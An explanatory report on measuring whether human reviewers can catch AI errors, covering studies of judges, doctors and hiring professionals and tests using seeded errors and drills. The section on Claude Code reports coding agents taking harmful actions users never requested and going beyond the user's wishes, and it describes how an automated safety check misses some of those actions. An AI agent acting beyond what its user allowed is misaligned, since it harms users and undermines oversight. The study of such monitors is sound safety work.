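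*Beyond AI advice* gives a formula that shows how these results can differ. Let *p* be the accuracy of people alone and *q* the accuracy of the AI alone. When the person would be wrong and the AI is right, the person accepts the AI's advice with probability *u*. When the person would be right and the AI is wrong, the person accepts it with probability *v*. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the person's accuracy with the AI is

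*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)*qu*.

Suppose caseworkers alone are right in 90% of cases and the AI alone in 95%. If, when the AI disagrees with them, caseworkers accept 80% of its correct advice and 30% of its incorrect advice, their accuracy with the AI is 96.3%, better than either alone. If they accept half of each, their accuracy is 92.5%, which is better than caseworkers alone but worse than the AI alone. These figures assume that caseworkers and the AI make mistakes independently. If the same error in a record, such as a wage entered twice, misleads both, caseworkers will correct fewer of the AI's mistakes.

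The pattern in the 92.5% example is common. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Gaube and colleagues use the term *synergy* for cases where people and AI together outperform either alone, and treat it as the most demanding level of effective oversight.

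Comparing reviewed decisions with the AI's decisions alone is the right way to judge whether human review adds anything. But this standard is too easy to meet if the AI is poor. Caseworkers could improve on a system that is right half the time and still do worse than they would without it. An agency deciding whether to introduce an AI should therefore also require that decisions be at least as good as those caseworkers make without it. That comparison should account for time, because caseworkers who work from the original records need 20 minutes per case instead of ten.

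Whether human review passes depends on the measure as much as the standard. The trial of 1,000 suspensions failed the AI-alone standard when measured by number of errors, since there were 50 both before and after review. It passed easily when measured by the cost of those errors, which fell from €25,000 to €13,000. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which supports using costs. The agency should choose the costs before it sees the results, because afterwards it could pick ones that make its review look successful.

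### Outcomes nobody observes

All these measures require knowing which outputs were wrong, which is sometimes impossible. If a bank officer grants a loan that the AI recommended refusing, the bank learns whether the borrower repays. If the officer refuses a loan that the AI recommended granting, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can't count how many of these refusals were mistakes.

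Other borrowers' repayment records do not reliably show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A loan officer may have refused an applicant after hearing that the applicant's employer was closing, a fact missing from the file. Applicants with similar files who got loans may have had safer jobs, so their repayments would make the refusal look like a mistake.

The agency has incomplete data on the errors its caseworkers miss. If it investigates every hold, it finds the 30 wrong suspensions that caseworkers stopped. But if only eight of the 20 claimants whose wrong suspensions went ahead appeal, it counts 38 errors instead of 50, and override recall appears to be 79% when it is really 60%. Making appeals harder would raise apparent recall further.

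One remedy is to assign cases to reviewers at random. Suppose a bank's AI recommends approving 2,000 loan applications, and the bank divides them randomly between two officers. The lenient officer refuses 100 of 1,000, and 45 of the remaining 900 borrowers default. The strict officer refuses 200, and 24 of the remaining 800 default. Because the division was random, both officers should have received about the same number of applicants who would default. By refusing 100 more applicants, the strict officer therefore prevented about 21 defaults and turned away about 79 people who would have repaid.

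The precision of those additional refusals is about 21%. If a default costs the bank five times the profit on a good loan, the rule given earlier requires precision above 17%, so the refusals are barely worthwhile. The estimate assumes that the strict officer would also refuse everyone whom the lenient officer refuses. It is also imprecise, because the number of prevented defaults could by chance be anywhere from about 5 to 37. A bank would need many more applications to be confident in the estimate.

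Random assignment also works for recommendations. The agency could hide the AI's recommendation in a random half of cases and compare caseworkers' decisions in the two halves to test whether they do worse with the AI than without it. To measure the AI alone, the agency could carry out a random share of recommendations without review. That would be acceptable for letters asking for payslips. The agency should not suspend someone's payment just to collect data after a caseworker has found a duplicate wage entry, but investigators can check the suspension recommendation against payslips without carrying it out.

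The agency can also follow up cases after the decision. It could obtain payslips for all 60 overridden suspensions and for a random quarter of the 940 others. That quarter would contain about five of the 20 missed errors, and multiplying the number found by four gives an estimate of the total. The investigators should not know which suspensions the caseworkers overrode, because this could influence their judgement.

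Investigators make mistakes too, and even a low error rate can greatly reduce measured recall. If they misclassified 5% of the 1,000 suspensions at random, they would label about 47 correct suspensions as wrong, nearly as many as the real errors. The caseworkers rightly let almost all of those suspensions stand, but each one they let stand would count as a miss, so measured recall would fall from 60% to about 32%.

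Experts often disagree about which outputs are wrong. Researchers measure agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Park and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 for whether an alert was appropriate and 0.28 for whether the doctor responded appropriately. Poly and colleagues found values from 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies they reviewed. Where agreement is low, the agency should have two investigators judge each case separately and settle their differences before it calculates recall. The agency can avoid much of this problem by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the files, because it then knows the right answer before any caseworker sees the case.

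## What studies of people overriding AI have found

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested whether users of its coding agent, Claude Code, would refuse a dangerous command. Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asks the user to allow or refuse each command before running it. In the study, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The swap changed only the prompt's text, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

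Anthropic tested the same commands on *auto mode*, in which an automated check built on a language model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The check blocked 937 commands, or 89%. These included 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

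| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, about 5%. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. The commands the check missed probably looked harmless to people too. Requiring a person's approval in addition to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

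A check could also catch most dangerous actions by blocking nearly everything, so its false alarms matter. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. If that rate still holds, the check catches 89% of dangerous actions, and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions it would block about 9 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable, because a coding agent can usually find another way to do its work after a block.

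The earlier version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to it overwriting the project's history. Users have an advantage over the check because they know what they meant by the request. Anthropic's testers had less of this advantage because they were not working on their own projects.

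### Why people approve so much

Fatigue explains only part of the result. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. More breaks would not have solved the problem, since even fresh testers approved most dangerous commands. They started out worse than the simulated reviewer in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, whose reliability never fell below 20% even when it was exhausted.

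Some of the decline may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, because people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic gives no figure for safe commands that testers refused, so readers cannot tell whether testers became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve commands.

A command can also be hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command is short and routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The paper examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to their files; some reports had both problems.

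*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and do not always understand the permission requests they are shown. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people may also stop refusing requests if they are unsure whether refusing has any effect. After one person refused several requests, the agent continued with a different approach, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

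According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. This may be because plans give users more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that plans and previews of file changes give the most information, and prompts for single commands give the least.

However, the gap does not prove that people are better at finding dangers in plans. Most single commands are harmless, so even careful users would reject few of them. A user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. To compare how well people find dangers in each format, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others.

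### What the test setting leaves open

The testers may have been less careful than developers with real projects, because they had no code of their own to lose and might have assumed that a test environment was safe. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which can make people more careful. The study's figure is precise for its own testers but could be too low or too high for developers at work.

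In real use, many developers seem to avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. If dangerous commands were spread evenly over sessions, and developers in the other 75% of sessions refused them as often as the testers did, manual approval would stop about 10% of dangerous commands. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had created rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run.

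Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of sessions with manual approval and 3% of those in auto mode, serious harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Anthropic does not report what share of sessions was flagged in each mode, so readers cannot rule this out.

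Anthropic makes the agent and published these results when it changed the default, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that ordinary differences in setting are unlikely to reverse it for routine prompts. The results are much weaker evidence about an expert who reviews a few important actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

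### Approving less and interrupting more

Users who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

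Anthropic concludes that people move from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, because someone who approves each command has less need to interrupt. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who interrupt for these reasons are directing the work, and might still miss a dangerous command.

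An interruption also has to come before the action can no longer be undone. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but a single command can delete files in less than one second. In a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Those need a check before they run, while watching and interrupting may be enough for most of the others.

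Experience may not have caused the change. People who prefer to supervise the agent lightly may be the ones who keep using it, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. New users also start with manual approval switched on. Anthropic says software is unusually easy to supervise because users can run it and see whether it works. A caseworker cannot test a decision to suspend someone's payment without stopping the payment.

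Human involvement also seems to decrease as tasks become more complex. In the same sample, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Claude Code partly offsets this by asking more than twice as many questions on its most complex tasks as on its simplest. That helps only if the agent can detect when it is uncertain, and agents often misjudge their own work.

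### Noticing that an AI has started to fail

While a developer who refuses a command has to spot one bad action, a doctor may have to notice that a system has become unreliable. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but had scripted its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and 0% of the next three groups of ten.

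The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, so their overrides replaced more right answers than wrong ones. In the last block all the advice was wrong, so their accuracy was also their override recall, the share of wrong advice they overrode. That 58% is 8 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

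After the experiment, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the share rose to 37.5%. Participants' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's advice. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a procedure that makes people think before they accept an answer. In the last block, people who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI's advice first. The spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval for this difference of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, so judging first may not have reduced accuracy. But the experiment does not support relying on it, even though Buçinca,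 Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

The results suggest why an independent first answer was not enough. Participants who judged first became less confident in their own answers as the AI got worse, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that participants knew how accurate the AI was supposed to be, so when it disagreed with them, they may have concluded that the mistakes were their own.

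The study was small, and the AI failed faster and more completely than most real systems would. The blocks always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing. They meant this as an extra sign of malfunction, but it may have confused people. Doctors in a clinic could examine the patient and consult other measurements, but they might also be tired and short of time.

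A real malfunction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, led to a better result. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Reports that score above a threshold become "mandatory" investigations, which a worker can decline only with a supervisor's approval. Staff later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values into the tool, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

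In a study of 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*) recalculated the tool's scores and compared them with workers' decisions. Workers overrode the tool, by not investigating, on 34% of all the reports it marked as mandatory and 43% of those it marked as mandatory by mistake.

Workers did better when the tool showed too little risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The investigations support these choices. After a visit, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others in that range.

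The "true" score here is only what the tool would have shown without the fault. That score can also be wrong about a family, and workers have to consider things it does not measure, so a worker who declined a correctly marked report did not necessarily make a mistake. Many of the score errors were also small, so the study does not show how workers would respond to a tool that was always wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers could correct errors because they heard the original call and could open the county's records. If the fault had set a family's count of earlier contacts with child welfare to zero, the records would still have shown those contacts. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. They made these decisions between 2015 and 2017, and people hired since then may not have the same skill at reading the records.

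In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, participants had only the recording, its visualisation and a few details about the patient. They could replay the sound if they were unsure, but they could not look for new evidence. This limit may explain more of the difference than any characteristic of doctors or child welfare workers.

### Overrides that reflect people's own preferences

An override can correct an unfair recommendation or replace a fair one with the person's own prejudice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested for both in a 2023 experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

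Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well. One group worked alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that following the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

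Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They favoured women when deciding without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the discriminatory AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, because participants overrode it in ways that matched their own preferences.

Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Frequent overriding therefore did not protect the applicants from discrimination. In later interviews, the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

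The tasks simulated decisions about jobs and loans, and no participant had to work with the person they chose. A more recent experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), used applications for 16 occupations and gave 528 people advice from simulated AI systems with racial preferences. The researchers found that participants "mirrored the AI", according to HRD's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?*. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious bias. Both experiments found that biased recommendations can shift people's decisions toward the same bias.

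### Judges who override a risk score

The largest study of decisions about people concerns bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, based on the risk that they would miss a court date or be arrested again, and judges made the final decision. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

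A strict judge releases fewer defendants, so fewer will miss court or be arrested again. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but the researchers could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

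On average, judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. If that average applies to all of the roughly 31,400 defendants the court released, the overrides led to about 750 more such cases. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random choices. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The split is the same in a later version of the study, published in *The Review of Economic Studies*.

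The better judges overrode no more often than the others and were no more experienced, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overestimated the importance of details like an out-of-state address.

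Unrelated cases also influenced the weaker judges. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out on release, they released fewer of the other defendants who came before them. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges showed no such fall.

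These judges had little chance to gather evidence. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant questions. A judge with an hour and a defence lawyer's full argument might do better, so the finding that discretion did harm on average in this court may not hold in every court.

Public pressure changed how often judges overrode an algorithm but did not improve their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' rates of misconduct hardly changed.

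A recommendation can also affect judges separately from the risk score behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without explicit recommendations to the judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common. McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025) that the predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the person commits a crime.

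The benefits agency could therefore change its override rate just by replacing "high risk of overpayment" with "suspend". Caseworkers who see only the risk have to make the decision themselves, but if they see "suspend" and disagree, they have to contradict the system. If override recall fell after such a change, retraining caseworkers would not address the cause, which would be the new wording.

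### Overrides that use outside knowledge

Businesses can test overrides more directly than courts can, because they can carry out both the person's choice and the machine's. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a US retailer of car parts. The retailer's software recommended removing products that sold poorly, to free shelf space. The merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations.

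For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random, across more than 30,000 products. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it by more than 23% for products new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). New products had little effect on the total because most products in the trial were established or in decline.

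The software had no sales history for a new part, but merchants could ask suppliers how it was selling elsewhere, and they confirmed in interviews that they often did. For an older part, the sales history already showed most of what a supplier could tell them, so a merchant who kept the part on the shelf was more likely to be wrong.

The retailer could have kept much of the benefit by allowing overrides only for new products. The experiment did not test that rule, and merchants might have responded by classifying more products as new. The experiment also measured profit, which is easier to quantify than the effects of a missed rent payment.

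*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a later study of sales forecasts at another large retailer, found a similar pattern. Managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Their overrides could make forecasts worse when other people pressured them or when their incentives conflicted with accuracy.

### When overrides helped and when they did harm

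The studies differ in their tasks, their measures and the quality of the AI, so comparing them can suggest causes but not prove them. The table shows the results alongside the evidence that people had.

| Setting | Evidence people had beyond the AI's | Effect of human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Coding commands | Little, because the project was not theirs | People stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands |
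| Heart sounds | None beyond the recording and basic patient details | People corrected some errors but did worse than without the AI |
| Child welfare reports | The call and the original records | People corrected some wrong scores |
| Hiring and lending | None; they saw the same facts as the generic AI | Overrides followed personal preferences and cost most participants money |
| Bail | Details of the charges, housing and health | About 10% of judges beat the algorithm and 90% did worse |
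| Car parts | Conversations with suppliers | Profit rose for new products and fell for the rest |

Overrides were most useful when people had information the machine lacked. In the hiring experiment, participants and the generic AI had the same facts about applicants by design, so participants could only weigh those facts differently, and they usually weighed them worse. The child welfare workers and the merchants had other evidence, which helped when the machine's data were wrong or missing.

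All the bail judges had facts that the algorithm ignored, but most of them made worse decisions by using them. The better judges picked out the facts that mattered, such as drug use, and were less affected by dramatic cases unrelated to the defendant. Years of experience did not show which judges were better, so an organisation that gives its staff more information would also have to measure each person's results to find out who uses the information well.

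The type of question seems to affect which mistake people make. In their review of earlier research, De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where someone could in principle establish the answer now, from prediction of what will happen later. Studies of diagnosis mostly report automation bias, while studies of prediction more often report *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to ignore a tool's advice after seeing that it can be wrong.

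The newer results broadly fit this pattern. People let too many errors through when the task was diagnosis, such as judging whether a command was dangerous or a heart sound was abnormal. In predicting whether a defendant would return to court or a part would sell, they overrode too many good recommendations. The hiring experiment fits only partly, since participants often rejected the AI's advice but still became more biased when the AI was biased.

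The benefits agency decides questions of fact and also makes predictions. When caseworkers check whether a claimant earned too much in March, which is a question of fact, the greater danger is that they accept a doubled wage entry. When they predict whether a claimant is likely to commit fraud, the agency should worry more that they will override a sound recommendation because of an address or a fraud case they heard about the day before.

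## How to test an override path

The benefits agency needs its own tests because studies of judges and doctors cannot show whether its caseworkers would catch a doubled wage entry, or whether a hold would reach the payment system in time. It should test the software first, because measuring how well caseworkers spot errors is of little use if their holds have no effect. It can then plant errors in the files to see which ones the caseworkers catch, and finish with an unannounced drill at night.

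### Testing the gate in a copy of the system

Jarmak describes a gate audit that checks whether a person's decision changes what the software does. The tester first names the action, the gate and the owner of the decision, and writes down what result would prove control. The tester then runs the test in a contained copy of the system, because a faulty gate on the live system would let a real suspension through.

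The tester tries every decision a person could make, disables each part of the gate in turn, and looks at what changed in the stored data. A message on the caseworker's screen does not count. For Case Hold, the audit might look like this:

| What the tester does | What the payment system's records should show |
|---|---|
| Places a hold, then runs the nightly batch, an urgent suspension and the script IT uses after a power cut | No suspension by any of the three routes |
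| Changes the suspension to an €80 deduction | No deduction until somebody approves the new amount |
| Cancels the suspension, then clears out old holds | No suspension |
| Leaves a selected case unopened until after 02:00 | No suspension that night |
| Approves a suspension, then corrects the wage record | No suspension until somebody approves it again |
| Switches off the hold database, the approval check and the network link, one at a time | No suspension, and an error report |
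| Approves a correct suspension | One suspension |

The test in the last row is needed because a gate that blocked everything would pass all the others. The tester should disable parts one at a time, since a part that blocks correctly can hide a fault in another. The tester should also test holds at different times, including one second before the batch program reaches the claimant.

Jarmak's audit includes an interview with the reviewer. Suppose a caseworker believes IT removes duplicate wage entries before the files arrive, and so checks only that each file belongs to the right person. If IT doesn't remove them, nobody is checking for duplicates, even though the override controls all work.

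A perfect score on a gate test is weak evidence that the whole override path is safe. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, a simulated robot in a space shared with people requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with a person's approval and some without. The gate blocked every unapproved request, and when the researchers removed it, all of those requests went ahead. The experiment shows that only the gate enforced the approval rule in the simulation.

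But a random draw supplied the approvals and no person took part, so the gate's 100% score did not depend on good judgement by the approver. The paper states that it did not test human judgement. The 100% result is also narrow, because in the main trials, which covered all kinds of unauthorised action, the full system let through 17 of 507. Some of these were actions that the robot was allowed to perform, but not in that environment.

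The paper states that its design halts all actions if the governing software crashes. An organisation that bought such a system should crash that software in a copy of the system and check whether all actions stop.

### Seeded errors

Airport security has a precedent for testing the operator. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners never see one, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener gets feedback on each test image, and the airport records the share that each screener finds. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they may screen bags again (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

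The method depends on realistic test images. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 test images, and they found 34% unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, lay where no attacker would hide them.

Screeners at this airport found 88% of test images. If they found every unrealistic one, they found only about 82% of the rest, so the recorded rate probably overstates the share of real weapons they would find. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the test images also do better in a separate certification test.

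To test with realistic errors, the agency could copy mistakes from its own records. It should not rely on past holds, because those contain only errors that caseworkers already catch. Appeals and random checks also reveal errors that caseworkers miss.

Some seeded errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. People may also find omissions harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 51% of planted false positives but only 40% of planted false negatives. At the agency, a test file might leave out the letter in which an employer corrected the wages.

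The errors in the test should also look normal. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. Some ran only general checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A test made up of obvious errors, such as blank fields and impossible dates, would therefore overstate how well caseworkers catch errors.

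If caseworkers read AI summaries, a summary seeded with an error has to sound like the others. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a technique in which a model rewrites a reply to make it materially wrong while keeping its style and fluency. The researchers checked during development that the errors were plausible. The agency would need a person to check the rewritten summaries too, because one could be correct by accident.

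Screeners who learn to look for badly inserted test images may stop looking for weapons, and caseworkers could learn to recognise an invented employer's name. The agency should also create test files with *correct* recommendations, so that recognising a test file does not reveal whether its recommendation is wrong. It should retire each file after use, because colleagues talk to each other about the files they have seen.

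Caseworkers would learn to check other files less carefully if errors were seeded in only one kind. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that test images looked far more realistic in bags than among loose items in a tray, and recommended using bags more often. But they would keep some in trays so that screeners still have a reason to search the trays.

**Protecting real people.** In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw a test image of what looked like an explosive. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the software normally displays "This is a test" after a short delay, but this time it did not. Staff searched the bags on the belt and found nothing. AviationPros reports that officials closed the checkpoints for two hours and that the disruption affected at least 120 flights. The screener acted correctly, and the harm came from relying on the message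 to end the test.

The agency should use invented claimants and never alter a real person's record. The payment system should reject any instruction about an invented claimant, so that a missed error has no effect even if the label fails. If caseworkers normally phone the employer, a colleague has to answer the invented employer's number. Engineers should keep the test files out of the agency's statistics and training data.

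Test files also take up review time needed for real cases. Thirty files a month take five hours, and the agency should pay for that extra time so that caseworkers can still review every selected case.

**Scoring the result.** A seeded error counts as caught only if the claimant would have kept the payment. A caseworker who writes "wages look odd" in the notes and then approves the suspension has missed the error. Experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with planted errors, yet they changed 21% of their own ratings after seeing wrong AI outputs and 17% after seeing correct ones. Disagreement with an AI and the final decision should therefore be measured separately, although these figures do not show that the experts failed to act, since some of their ratings were already right and needed no change.

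### How many errors to seed

ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to document the sample size and tolerable error rate for their tests. Both need to be set before testing, because a weak safeguard can show no errors in a small sample.

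Suppose caseworkers catch all 30 seeded errors. If their true miss rate were *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent errors would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a miss rate of 10%, that chance is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. A perfect result is therefore just unlikely enough to rule out miss rates above about 10% at 95% confidence. A convenient approximation for the highest plausible rate is 3/*n*:

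| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

If caseworkers missed 10% of the 350 wrong suspensions that reach them each month, 35 would go through. If the 30 seeded errors consist of ten duplicates, ten omissions and ten mistaken identities, caseworkers could catch all 30 and their true miss rate for any one type could still be as high as 26%. Seeding 300 copies of the same doubled wage entry would show only how well caseworkers catch doubled wage entries.

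The more errors a test includes, the more precisely the agency can measure caseworkers' recall, the share of errors they catch. If they catch 18 of 30, their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. Comparing individual caseworkers takes far more errors, since 300 shared among ten people come to only 30 each.

Seeding too many errors can distort the test by making errors more common than usual. Adding 30 would hardly matter among the selected suspensions, which are often wrong already. But if only two in 1,000 letters contain a mistake, adding 30 would make errors 16 times as common, and caseworkers might become much more alert. The agency could instead seed a few letters each month and combine the results over a year, provided nothing important changes in the meantime.

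Software usually gives the same result under the same conditions, so a tester learns more by varying the route, the timing and the part that fails than by repeating the gate audit 300 times.

### An unannounced drill

Even if the gate and the caseworkers pass their tests, the override path can fail at night because a password has expired or the duty manager's phone is off. A drill tests the whole path, from the alarm to the changed outcome. Jarmak recommends testing a role's powers with the account that role uses, because an administrator demonstrating Batch Stop shows only that an administrator can use it.

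For example, at 01:20 on an ordinary weeknight, an observer loads a separate test batch of 3,000 invented claimants. The duty manager has to notice the alarm, log in and stop the batch. The observer notes the time of each step and checks how many suspensions went through. On another night the duty manager does not answer, and the on-call IT manager has to act as deputy. On a third night neither answers, and the program should hold the batch by itself after 15 minutes.

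The agency should also run a drill on a night when both managers are available. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system and found that neither of its two designated overseers might take responsibility. The drill would show whether each manager assumes the other has pressed the button.

A drill can trigger a real alert. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency held a drill without notice at a change of shift. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), reports that a supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." Two of the three officers on duty understood that it was an exercise. The third, who according to a written statement heard only "This is not a drill," sent a real missile alert to the whole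 state.

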